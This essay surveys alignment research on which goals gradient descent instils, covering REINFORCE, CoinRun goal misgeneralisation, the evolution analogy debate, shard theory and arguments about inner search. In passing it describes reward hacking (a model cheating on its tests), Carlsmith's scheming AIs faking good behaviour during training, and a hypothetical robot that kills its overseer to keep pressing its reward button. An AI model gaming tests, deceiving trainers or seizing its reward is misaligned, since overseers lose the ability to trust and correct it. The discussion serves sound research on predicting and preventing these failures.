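# What values gradient descent produces: predictions from treating training as a greedy local search

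## Training as a greedy local search, and what it leaves undetermined

Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots, image classifiers and game-playing agents. A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the search for good values for them. A computer measures how badly the network does on some examples, works out which tiny change to the weights would cut the error fastest, makes that change, and repeats the process.

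Many of the resulting systems act as if they have goals. A game-playing agent heads for the exit, and a coding assistant works on a bug until the tests pass. These goals came from the training steps, not from a programmer writing them into the weights. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, want to predict which goals training will produce. One argument is that each step improves the score from the network's current weights without regard to weights further away, so perhaps such steps can reach only some goals. Whether this leads to useful predictions is disputed.

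### Hill climbing, and how it gets stuck

Gradient descent is a form of greedy local search, or hill climbing. It holds one candidate solution at a time, considers only small changes to it, and takes the change that improves the score most. According to *Greedy Local Search*, a set of Northwestern University lecture slides, the method needs a rule for which candidates count as neighbours, a score, and only enough memory for the current candidate, the next one and the best so far.

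*Iterative Best Improvement*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, uses a small scheduling problem to show how the method fails. Five deliveries, A to E, each need a numbered time slot, and the score is the number of rules the schedule breaks. The search starts from A=2, B=2, C=3, D=2, E=1, which breaks three rules: A and B must differ, B and D must differ, and C must come before D. The best single change moves B to slot 4, which leaves one broken rule. The search is then stuck because no single change lowers the score further.

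Yet a perfect schedule exists: A=4, B=2, C=3, D=4, E=1. Reaching it from the stuck schedule takes three changes, to D, then A, then B. The first raises the number of broken rules from one to two, so a search that accepts only improvements never makes it. The stuck schedule is a local optimum, meaning it is better than all its neighbours, and the perfect one is a global optimum, meaning no schedule is better. The textbook adds that a different starting schedule, or a different choice between equally good changes, can lead to a different result.

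### The two update rules

Gradient descent applies the same idea to numbers that vary smoothly. Its rule is

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

θ (theta) is the list of all the network's weights, and the arrow means "replace the left side with the right". L is the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. ∇L, the gradient, is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The minus sign therefore moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. η (eta), the learning rate, is a small positive number that scales the step.

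The Northwestern slides work through an example with one weight, x, and a loss that falls to zero at x = 2. (The figures fit a loss of (x − 2)² and a learning rate of one sixth.) The search starts at x = 5, where the gradient is 6, and the first step moves x to 4. The next two steps move it to 3.33 and 2.89, and after fourteen steps x is 2.01. Each step is shorter than the last because the slope flattens near the minimum.

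This rule needs a loss, and a loss usually needs right answers to compare with. In reinforcement learning there are none. An agent acts, and a reward arrives, perhaps only at the end of the attempt, or episode. Policy gradient methods train on that. The oldest well-known one is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, and an appendix to *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives its update in a form equivalent to this:

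θ ← θ + α Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The policy, π, is the network seen as a chooser of actions: π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that it gives to action aₜ in situation sₜ, at step t of the episode. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to nudge the weights so as to make that action more likely next time. Gₜ, the return, says how hard to nudge. It adds up the rewards from step t onwards,

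Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Σₜ sums over the steps of the episode, and α is again a learning rate. The sign is now a plus, because reward is something to climb.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) says the update raises the log-probability "of actions that lead to high returns" and lowers it for actions that lead to low ones. But if rewards are never negative, REINFORCE pushes up every action the agent took, some harder than others. The common fix, described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is to subtract a baseline from Gₜ. The baseline is an estimate of the return the agent would normally get from that situation, so actions that did worse than usual become less likely.

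Neither formula contains a term for goals. REINFORCE strengthens whatever in the network made the rewarded action more likely, whether that was a plan, a reflex or a quirk that happened to work.

### Where training departs from plain hill climbing

Both rules are local, since a gradient describes the slope only at the current weights. They are also greedy, because neither accepts a worse result now for a better one later. Vegesna and Dahal (2025) write in *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training* that this kind of search is efficient but settles into a single minimum and cannot explore the others. Carlsmith (2023) applies the point to motives in *Scheming AIs*, a study of whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training. Training cannot jump straight to a motive that would score better. It has to get there through tiny changes to the weights, each of which already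 raises reward, so a motive that raises reward only once it is complete may be out of reach.

Gradient descent differs from hill climbing in ways that matter to the argument. Hill climbing compares neighbouring solutions before it moves, whereas gradient descent calculates the slope at its current point and takes a step, which can raise the loss if it is too long. In the usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the slope is calculated from a random batch of the data, so a step that lowers the loss on the batch may raise it on the whole dataset. This noise can move a network out of a shallow local optimum. Simulated annealing, another method in the Northwestern slides, deliberately does something similar by allowing some bad moves early on and fewer later.

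The search also retains some memory of earlier steps. Large language models are trained with optimisers such as Adam, which keep a running average of past gradients, according to *Gradient Descent*, an explainer from the company ZeroEntropy. This average acts as momentum and can carry the weights across a small bump in the loss that the slope alone would not let them cross.

The number of dimensions matters more. A point is a local optimum only if the loss rises in every direction from it. This happens easily in a small problem, such as one with five deliveries. With billions of weights, a point where the slope is zero is almost always a saddle, meaning that the loss still falls in some direction. Some researchers conclude that the small steps hardly constrain the outcome, because SGD will find a way to a better network if one exists. Carlsmith reports this view and a hypothesis from Mingard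 and colleagues that SGD behaves roughly as if it drew random networks from the starting distribution until one performed well enough. If so, the path doesn't matter. Carlsmith considers the supporting experiments weak evidence, notes that evolution also searches a space of many dimensions and still seems constrained by the path it takes, and guesses that the path matters in training too.

Reinforcement learning involves another departure, because the agent's own behaviour supplies the data. Suppose a logistic policy has one weight and two actions, and picks the first action with probability p. If only that action earns a reward, of 1, the average REINFORCE step on the weight is α·p(1 − p), where α is the learning rate. This is 0.25α at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001α at p = 0.001, roughly 250 times smaller for the same reward. An action that the policy never tries is not reinforced at all.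 The search is therefore local in behaviour as well as in weights, and extra dimensions don't fix that.

### What a learned value is, and why good behaviour does not reveal it

A value, or motive, is something inside a trained system that makes it choose actions because they lead to a certain outcome, however simple. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, uses a similar concept, the "X-seeker", which favours whatever actions it believes will lead to X. X can be as simple as a closing bracket after each opening one. The essay uses motives to describe how a system's inputs map to its outputs, and doesn't claim that the weights contain anything shaped like a motive. It also acknowledges that any behaviour fits this description if X can be the action itself. Attributing a value to a system is therefore useful only if the value predicts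 what the system will do in new situations.

Values are hard to infer from behavior because they concern why an agent acts. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game that has become the standard example of this problem. The agent starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. On such levels, an agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants only to go right make the same moves and earn the same reward.

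Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, offer a formalism that makes the problem exact. They call the reward that the designer chose the intended objective, R, and the reward that the agent appears to optimise the behavioural objective, R′. To infer an objective from a recorded run τ (tau), they apply Bayes' rule: the probability of an objective given the run is proportional to its prior probability, η(R), times the probability that an agent with that objective would produce the run, p(τ | R). (Their η is a probability, unrelated to the learning rate above.) For "get the coin" and "go right" on the training levels, p(τ | R) and p(τ | R′) are equal. They cancel, which leaves

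η(R | τ) / η(R′ | τ) = η(R) / η(R′)

The odds after watching are the odds before watching. A million more levels with the coin on the right would not shift them.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles well, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a proxy goal, an outcome that went together with reward in training but is not what the designer wanted.

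Even this test did not identify a single goal. An agent drawn to the tall wall at the end of each level would also have run past the coin, and only further experiments favoured "move right" over "move to the wall". The agents also seemed to respond somewhat to the coin, since they missed it less often than a policy that could not see it. Skill may explain a result like that. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent did 3.63% better than a baseline that picks at random among rightward moves, but this gap could come merely from avoiding monsters and lava.

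The result changes when training includes levels that distinguish the two goals. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agents became far better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to produce an agent that sought coins anywhere.

A tie in reward need not leave the outcome to chance. The agents trained by Langosco and colleagues consistently went right across training runs with different random seeds. Two motives that earn equal reward can still be reinforced unequally, because the update after a successful episode strengthens each part of the network according to how much it contributed to the moves and how readily its weights can change. A simple tendency to move right may have contributed more than a coin detector, and its weights may change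 more readily. Inductive bias is whatever makes a training method produce one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well, so any forecast of values in a case like CoinRun is a claim about inductive bias.

Such forecasts matter more outside games. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a sequel to the essay on X-seekers, discusses reward hacking, in which a model cheats on its tests instead of doing the task. One model might do this out of a set of narrow habits that were rewarded in training, and another because it aims for a high score. The two could have identical training records, but only the second has a reason to look for new and more drastic ways to score once they become available.

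### Rival predictions

Motives that lead to more reward gain influence over behaviour, so the motive that earns the most reward should end up controlling it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* develops this idea into a method, which makes definite predictions when the reward is flawed. If some of a coding agent's tests are wrong, the method predicts a wish to pass the tests rather than a wish to write correct code, because the first earns more reward. It makes no prediction about CoinRun, where the competing motives score equally. The method also assumes that training runs long enough to find the top score. According to the essay, this is doubtful for current models, many of which probably finish training without ever trying certain hacks that would have increased their reward.

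**Among motives that score equally well, training favors the simplest.** Langosco and colleagues expected a network to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy relies on features that are simpler or easier to learn, or when feedback on the proxy is more frequent. "Go right" is the same in every level and doesn't require recognizing coins, so the rule correctly predicts the result in CoinRun. But it is hard to define "simple" before seeing the result. A goal that can be stated in a few words may need complex machinery to act on, and training has to build all of that machinery in the weights. One mathematical theory of the tradeoff between complexity and regret (the gap between the reward a policy earns and the best achievable) tries to supply a measure.

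**Training reaches the motive nearest the starting point.** The best evidence for this comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which compares reinforcement learning with training on fixed example answers. Suppose a model gives one correct answer to a question with probability 0.3, another with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling gives the two correct ones probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, which preserves their three-to-one ratio. Of all the ways to be always right, this one is closest to the original model by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The paper proves that policy gradient with a pass-or-fail reward converges to that closest solution if the available policies form a convex set (any blend of two of them is also available), a condition real networks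 need not satisfy.

Their experiments support this. At equal accuracy on science questions, two methods that trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on its own answers kept it closer to the original model than two methods that used answers from elsewhere. The difference came from whether the answers were the model's own, and using wrong answers as negative examples had little effect.

Extending the prediction from answers to motives is less secure. KL divergence compares outputs, and the coin-seeker and the right-goer have the same outputs on CoinRun's training levels. The divergence between them is therefore zero, and the theorem doesn't determine which one training will produce. Carlsmith discusses a version of the prediction that concerns motives directly, in which SGD turns a model towards the nearest goal that would earn maximum reward. But he uses "nearest" as shorthand for whatever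 change SGD will in fact make. Until someone measures nearness independently, that version can explain results afterwards but predicts little in advance.

**Early motives may persist.** What a network learns first may shape everything it learns later, which is a form of path dependence. The essay on behavioural selection gives the example of a model that is penalised a few times for a crude hack early in training. It may never try anything like that hack again, and so never discover a subtle variant that would have gone undetected and earned high reward. This follows from the formula α·p(1 − p), which is close to zero when an action's probability p is close to zero, so an action that has become very unlikely can hardly become likely again. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides experimental support. Its maze agents kept some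 preference for features of their first goal after a second round of training had rewarded a different one. If this effect is strong, a forecaster needs to know the training history as well as the final reward, and the behavioural selection model is much less useful, as the essay acknowledges.

**No useful prediction is possible.** Langosco and colleagues warn that if complex tasks are full of proxies, the trained system's objectives may be very hard to foresee. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, written to accompany a scenario of rapid AI progress, lists candidates for what its imagined Agent-3 would want, including high scores on the training metric and goals that were merely correlated with reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds a reason for doubt unrelated to gradients. A capable system may revise its aims by reflecting on them, and this reflection might turn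 out to be the main cause of what it wants. The sceptical position is easy to hold after the fact, when some story can always be found for whatever motive appeared, but it is weakest against a forecast written down before the result was known.

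## Natural selection and human motives

Natural selection, the oldest search known to have produced minds with values, is also greedy and local. Its candidates are genomes. A genome's neighbours are those that a mutation or a reshuffling of the parents' genes can reach, and the score is how well the resulting bodies reproduce in current conditions. Unlike gradient descent, natural selection holds a whole population of candidates at once, but it still favours changes for their immediate effects, not for what they might later make possible. One well-known result is a nerve in the giraffe that runs from the brain down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and climbs back up to the voice box, a detour of several metres. Each slight lengthening of the neck required only a slightly longer nerve, and apparently no small change would have rerouted it.

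Biologists call the score inclusive genetic fitness. It counts an organism's own offspring, plus the extra offspring that its help gives to relatives:

inclusive fitness = own offspring + Σᵢ rᵢbᵢ

Here bᵢ is the number of extra offspring that relative i has because of the help, and rᵢ is relatedness, roughly the chance that the relative shares a given gene by descent. For a full sister, r is ½, so helping her raise two extra children counts as much as having one child.

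### From fitness to food, sex and status

Selection for fitness shaped human beings, yet hardly anyone has ever wanted fitness itself. People want food, sex, status and the company of particular others, and most humans who ever lived had never heard of genes. In ancestral conditions these wants led to behaviour that raised fitness, and they persisted when conditions changed. In *Adaptation Executors*, Yudkowsky and Grognor give the example of taste. If taste adjusted to promote fitness, people with too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. Contraception is a starker case, since couples use it to have sex without having children. If men wanted fitness itself, they would be eager to donate sperm.

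*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes the objective that a search selects on from the objective, if any, that the resulting system pursues, and applies this distinction to evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky drew on evolution in *AGI Ruin* (2022) to argue that training an AI hard on an exact loss function does not necessarily make that function the AI's goal. He and Nate Soares gave the argument a chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares explained on the Clearer Thinking podcast why the mismatch might stay hidden for a long time. A taste for sugar and fat once led people to eat healthily, and the gap between what they liked and what was good for them became large only after people had invented Oreos and Doritos.

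One clear exception is enough to refute the general claim that selection for X always produces a creature that wants X, and humans appear to be one. A single case is much weaker evidence about how often such exceptions occur or what the creature wants instead.

### How far people miss the target

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepts that people don't maximise inclusive fitness but thinks the usual telling exaggerates the gap. People do have a fairly strong desire for thriving descendants, he argues, and further selection would make it stronger. (He was replying to Alex Turner, in a wider dispute about whether training produces agents that want reward.)

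Some arithmetic helps his case. Suppose that a fraction p of a population carries a gene variant, and that carriers leave a fraction s more offspring than everyone else. In the simplest model, the change in p over one generation is about

Δp ≈ s·p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p), which also appeared in the REINFORCE step for a policy with two actions, similarly makes rare variants spread slowly. If a variant made people want children more, and gave its carriers 10% more of them, it would take about 46 generations to go from a tenth of the population to nine tenths, or about 900 years at 20 years a generation. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, so natural selection has had almost no time to respond to it. Modern behaviour is therefore weak evidence about where the search would end up.

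Still, wanting grandchildren is different from wanting fitness. *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about the argument, includes the suggestion that people who could move their minds to a better medium would have no reason to keep DNA, which nobody had heard of before the 19th century. More selection might produce a strong desire for large families, but that would still be a proxy for fitness, though a closer one. Christiano's reply counts against the idea that training produces wants unrelated to its target, but it doesn't show that selecting for something makes people want that thing.

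*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* offers a blunter defence: human intelligence enormously increased the number of human genes. It argues that if intelligent species tended to drift away from reproduction and die out, the fossil record should hold the ruins of dinosaur and elephant civilisations. This is evidence about how much the mismatch has reduced reproduction so far, but not about motives, because a creature can score highly while wanting something else, as the CoinRun agents that later ran past the coin did throughout their training.

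Another objection is that evolution did not select for genetic fitness itself. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that, if the analogy holds, AI systems should be much more likely to do what training selected them for. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and the traits selection favoured in humans included appetite and sexual desire, which people still have. Described this way, evolution produced what it selected for. But this defence redefines the target as the dispositions that scored well, while a developer usually cares about the score or whatever it was meant to measure. A disposition such as "moves right" can score well in training without being what the developer wanted.

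### What each search changes

Quintin Pope has made the fullest case that we can learn little about AI training from evolution. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), he points out that selection changes genomes, a genome sets up a brain with a learning process and built-in reward circuits, and the brain then learns its values from experience. Selection therefore changes values only indirectly, while gradient descent changes them directly, because the weights it adjusts are where a network stores what it has learned. *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) compares the genome to the training code and the brain's pattern of connections to the weights. Steve Byrnes had earlier proposed a similar "genome = code" comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*.

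Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the searches differ. Several of the figures below come from *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of their book's online supplement.

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What a step changes | How common each gene variant is; genes then shape a brain that learns | All the weights the developer is training, directly |
| How it finds a direction | Random variation, then unequal reproduction | A calculated slope for each weight |
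| Length of a step | One generation, about 20 years | One batch of data |
| Size of a step | Depends on the advantage s and on existing variation | Depends on the slope and on a learning rate that the developer sets |
| Information gained per step | A handful of bits | Potentially far more, from a slope for each of billions of weights |
| Storage | About 750 megabytes of DNA | About 810 gigabytes for 405 billion weights at two bytes each |

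The difference in information between gradient descent and natural selection is largest when a model learns to predict text, because every word of the data supplies a correct answer. Reinforcement learning is closer to evolution in this respect, because a pass-or-fail reward at the end of an episode carries at most one bit, however many weights the update changes. The direction of the update is still calculated, unlike that of a random mutation.

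A brain learns a great deal between one step of evolution and the next. Pope estimates in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Genes pass none of this learning to the next generation, though culture passes on some. Pope concludes that comparing ancestral with modern humans is not like comparing an AI in training with the same AI in use, because a modern person is a new brain trained from birth on different data. Two separately trained systems usually differ more than one system does when it meets new situations, so the analogy with evolution makes AI training look less predictable than it is.

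He applies this to ice cream, a favourite example of Yudkowsky's. When someone eats ice cream, inherited circuits register a reward, and the person becomes more inclined to seek out ice cream. He writes that the lesson for developers is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He adds that this may be hard, because the reward functions in modern training are often themselves learned, and nobody knows exactly what they reward.

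The two-level structure explains much of the human case, but the same failure can happen without it. The CoinRun agents had no genome; gradient steps set their weights directly. They were already trained when they encountered the displaced coin, rather than learning afresh in the changed levels, and they still ran past it. Pope's advice wouldn't have prevented this, since training had never rewarded an agent for missing the coin. It had only lacked levels where going right didn't also lead to the coin.

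Pope has another argument that holds up better under this comparison. Ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive fitness, so none of them could value it, and selection cannot favour a trait that nobody has. In the formula above, p = 0 gives Δp = 0. He compares evolution to someone trying to steer a plane to a particular airport by shaping its fuselage at takeoff, without knowing where the airport is. Language models, by contrast, learn about human values from their training text, so training can attach a motive to those concepts.

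That removes one obstacle, but it doesn't show that training will use the concept. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk, and can likewise predict friendly behaviour without being friendly. They also draw a pessimistic conclusion from how little information the genome can hold. Early humans needed to look like good friends, and the genome had no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe, so a few genes that made them real friends were a simple way to achieve this. Gradient descent has room for an enormous number of separate conversational patterns, so it has less need of the simple solution.

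Pope doubts the premise that evolution would favour simpler solutions than gradient descent if both trained the same network, and he notes that gradient descent already has a strong bias towards simplicity. Nobody has run the comparison that would settle this for motives such as honesty. Both sides start from the same fact about the genome and reach opposite forecasts, so that fact alone evidently doesn't determine the forecast.

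### The 2025 exchange

The book brought these arguments to a larger audience. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* called its central step, from strange human tastes to alien AI preferences, "barely justified". The philosopher William MacAskill listed ways in which AI developers are better placed than evolution. They can watch a model in a wide range of situations, including ones chosen to make it fail. They can shape one mind in fine detail throughout training, inspect its internals to some extent, and train against a desire for power. He added that developers are trying to make models that pursue the intended goals even in unfamiliar environments, whereas evolution was not trying to make creatures that would pursue fitness in them.

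Rob Bensinger, in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), granted that developers have many tools that evolution lacked, but argued that these fall far short of what a race to superintelligence would require. He wrote that the analogy to evolution illustrates that the link between a training target and a mind's final goals is complex and contingent by default. He then argued, without relying on evolution, that selection for success tends to produce minds with many internal drives whose combined effect happens to be success in training. He added that current AI systems show signs of such drives, and that developers' fixes seem to cover up the symptoms, as when a safeguard fails once the user switches to Portuguese.

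This version is easier to test because it depends mostly on what researchers find in neural networks and less on evolution. The CoinRun results partly support both sides. Moving the coin in a few training levels largely repaired the agents, which is the kind of intervention that MacAskill has in mind and that no genome ever received. But the researchers knew which two goals they needed to separate, while Bensinger worries about drives that nobody has thought to test for.

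*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues that dog breeding is a better comparison than natural selection. Breeders, like AI developers, choose both the environment and the behaviour they reward. Over some ten thousand years, they turned wolves into animals with lower baseline stress hormones and a strong oxytocin response to human faces, and many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. The essay argues that gradient descent should work even better because it makes targeted changes to weights, while breeders have to wait for useful mutations to occur by chance. Christiano similarly suggests that if careful and friendly people bred humans for friendliness, the resulting humans would plausibly stay friendly until their abilities were far beyond today's.

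Dogs are good evidence that deliberately chosen selection pressure can produce reliable behaviour in familiar conditions, but they don't show much about what happens when an animal gains many more options. Human wants diverged from fitness when humans gained such options. The breeding essay concedes this limit, suggesting that superintelligent dogs might replace humanity with ideal owners.

### Which proxies selection produces

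Pope argues that if researchers understand why something happened in evolution, and that cause is absent from AI development, they should stop citing evolution in forecasts of AI progress, even as an illustration. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. Both have a point. The human case refutes "selected for X, therefore wants X" whatever mechanism produced human motives. But it can help predict what an AI will want only if the same mechanism picks one proxy over another in both evolution and AI training.

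Hubinger and colleagues describe a candidate for that mechanism. For early humans to want fitness, their genome would have had to encode a model of DNA and of everything that affects its spread, because they could not have inferred one from anything they saw or felt. Food and pain show up directly in the senses, so a short genetic specification is enough to make a creature care about them. Selection should therefore favour proxies that can be specified briefly, given what the learner can observe. Langosco and colleagues expected much the same of networks, and their point about frequent feedback also applies here, because a meal gives feedback within minutes while fitness takes generations.

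The rule predicts the kinds of things people will want but not the particular things they will pursue. A forecaster who knew that sugar once signalled calories might have guessed ice cream. Sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories and one of the book's own examples, is harder to foresee. It is even hard to say whether sucralose works for or against reproductive success. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* argues that it brings people closer to reproductive success by limiting obesity, which harms fertility.

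The same rule may give a different kind of answer for a language model. Its training text describes both human values and how developers train and grade models, so the model can learn either concept without anything like an inborn model of DNA. How easily a motive can be built explains why humans don't want fitness, but it doesn't by itself rule out a model that wants what its developers intended or one that wants a high grade. In 2022 Pope gave evolution about 4% of the weight in his thinking about how training shapes values and human learning about 60%, then added a note that he had shifted much of this weight from biology to results from machine learning.

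## An agent rewarded when a person smiles: one objective or many habits

Natural selection gave people many wants instead of one. In August 2022 Alex Turner posed a thought experiment about whether gradient descent would do the same to an AI. A huge neural network controls a robot while a person watches through a webcam. Whenever the robot makes the person smile, the person presses a button, and the training algorithm reinforces the computations that led up to the smile. The network is first pretrained on several kinds of data. It then explores cleverly, and its tasks get harder until it is generally intelligent.

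Turner expected a robot rewarded when a person smiles to learn many computations, each active only in certain situations, such as a tendency to tell a joke when a person is near. Two common predictions instead give the robot a single aim. In one, it wants its reward button pressed, so it eventually kills the person and presses the button forever. In the other, it wants smiles, so it paralyses the person's face into one. Turner thought both predictions improbable or at least unsupported, because each assumes that training combines many separate reinforcements into one powerful aim. He was 80% confident that it is very hard to train an agent that, after reflecting on its aims, would maximise only the usual candidates, such as reward or the number of happy people.

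### Shard theory

Turner's guess came from shard theory, which he developed with Quintin Pope. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, explains the theory with an example. When a person sees a friend smile, the reward centre in the person's brain activates. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to this, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke. This strengthening influences later decisions in similar situations.

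The Alignment Forum's *Shard Theory* page defines shards as computations in a brain or artificial network that become active in certain contexts and steer behaviour. For example, a shard formed by drinking juice makes the agent more likely to choose plans it expects to end in juice. Reinforcing a shard makes it more likely to activate again in similar contexts, and when several shards are active, they compete to steer behaviour. An overview also titled *Shard Theory* describes the programme's aim as explaining how an agent's learned values depend on its reinforcement schedule (what was reinforced and when).

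The REINFORCE rule shows why habits might stay tied to contexts. Suppose the robot either tells a joke or stays silent, and tells the joke with probability

p = σ(Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ(s))

Here φᵢ(s) is 1 if feature i is present in situation s and 0 if it is absent, wᵢ is the weight on that feature, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. After a joke that earns a return G, each weight changes by

Δwᵢ = αG(1 − p)φᵢ(s)

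A weight changes only if its feature is present. If a joke at a dinner table makes a person smile, the weights on "person nearby" and "dinner table" rise, and the weight on "empty street" does not change.

The same formula shows how one objective could unite the habits. Suppose the robot earns 1,000 smiles, spread evenly over ten settings. A feature found in only one setting gets about 100 pushes, and a feature present in all ten gets about 1,000. If the network already represents something like "this will make the person smile", perhaps from pretraining, that feature gets a push from every success. So even in this simple model, the outcome depends on how varied the training is and on which features exist early enough to get those pushes.

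Shard theory gives little guidance on how to count shards. One early reader asked how many neurons make up a shard, and whether neurons can move from one shard to another during training. Without answers, researchers can describe almost any mixture of behaviours as a set of shards after observing it, so the theory is most informative when they use it to predict which contexts will activate which drive.

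### The compression argument

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied to Turner that a spread of situational habits could probably be ruled out, because a search procedure with a simple goal is far more compact. Hubinger and colleagues had made the same argument in 2019. A network could store the right response to every situation, or it could store a goal and a general method for finding actions that serve it, and work out each response when the need arises. Suppose there are n situations, each needing a rule b bits long, while the search procedure takes S bits and the goal takes g. Search is the shorter description when

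S + g < nb

If the search procedure and goal together took 10,000 bits and each situation needed its own 50-bit rule (invented figures), search would take fewer bits than the rules once there were more than 200 situations.

For this to matter, training must also favour short descriptions. John Wentworth (2022) argues in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* that it does, because compact mechanisms fill more of the space of possible weights. A mechanism that fixes only some weights leaves the others free to take any value, so many different networks contain it. Suppose each fixed weight must fall within a particular tenth of its range. A mechanism that fixes k weights then occupies a fraction 0.1ᵏ of the space, and one that fixes ten fewer occupies ten billion times as much. Training is therefore more likely to find the mechanism that fixes fewer weights.

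Wentworth left open whether the robot would want smiles, because some other compact proxy might correlate almost perfectly with button presses throughout training. He guessed that a few tens of simple proxies generate all human values, and that machine learning would probably produce fewer.

The argument also assumes that a single goal serves in every situation. One commenter disputed this, arguing that a network can compress its goals the same way it compresses its plans, by storing a procedure that produces a suitable goal for each situation. Another replied that the disagreement was about words, because a procedure that produces one aim in chess and another in football has the goal of winning. But the difference matters for predicting what an agent will do in a new situation. A fixed goal determines what the agent will aim for there, whereas a goal-producing procedure might produce an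 aim that only superficially resembles those that succeeded before.

### What a search costs to run

Ivan Vendrov at first agreed with Wentworth, but he expected a search procedure with a simple objective to emerge only from training on a massive number of tasks. He thought Turner would be right about a network trained only on smiles, because n in the inequality above would be too small for the generality of search to give the network any advantage.

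Vendrov soon changed his mind about the rest and explained why in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). By "search" he means evaluating candidates and returning the best. The compression argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description that produces the right behaviour, however long that description takes to run. His extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until the order happens to be right. The program is tiny, but sorting ten different items takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average.

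Human programmers often prefer short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent works under a different constraint, since it adjusts a computation of fixed size. Vendrov gives the example of a network limited to 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. A search inside the network would use part of that capacity on options it then rejects, while a bundle of ready-made responses could use all of it to respond well.

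Vendrov also doubts that gradient descent selects much for short descriptions. Developers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours a low L2 norm, √(Σwᵢ²). Small weights need not have a short description. The list (100, 0, 0) has a shorter description than (0.37, −0.52, 0.81), but its norm is 100, while the other's is about 1.03. In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Vendrov added that if learned policies were so compact, developers should be able to compress a model like GPT-3 into 10 to 100 times fewer weights. He wrote that performance instead dropped dramatically after about a twofold reduction.

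Lucius Bushnaq replied in the same discussion that if half the directions in weight space were free, that would already be a very large region. He added that a free direction may run across many weights, so it might not be possible to exploit it by deleting individual ones. He also had some mathematics suggesting that low norm and low complexity might be roughly equivalent. Vendrov agreed that this would undermine his own position if it held up.

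Wentworth's essay gives a better answer to the question of how much computation search takes. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store first looks for a gap in the calendar, because free time is scarce and shops are plentiful, and then chooses a shop near wherever they will be. They don't list complete plans and discard the bad ones. This is an example of problem relaxation, in which the planner ignores most of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the solution as a guide. Someone in a maze, for instance, can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a rough guide for exploring. Large problems also break down into smaller ones of the same kind, so a search procedure is more useful if it can accept any goal.

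Vendrov wrote that the essay had moved him substantially towards expecting inner search, despite the computation it requires. He noted that the point about smaller problems applied only to networks that can loop, which excluded transformers, the design behind most language models. That exception matters less now that language models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, because each piece of text becomes an input to the next step. Vendrov still rejected the compression argument.

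Wentworth's strongest case is for a reusable planner, but a planner that accepts any goal gives no reason to expect the agent to have only one. A joke-telling shard and a juice-seeking shard could both use it. Wentworth described efficient search as relying on stored solutions and rules of thumb suited to the environment. Turner replied that this was roughly what he had meant by contextually activated computations.

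### Agents that need no further correction

Thane Ruthenis's *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* (2022) argues for a single objective without relying on compactness. A greedy search keeps changing an agent as long as it can find an improvement, and over time the corrections tend to shrink. The search therefore favours designs that "pre-empt any update" by already acting as the next correction would have made them act. Ruthenis expects training to move agents towards general problem-solvers that serve one fixed goal, known as wrapper-minds.

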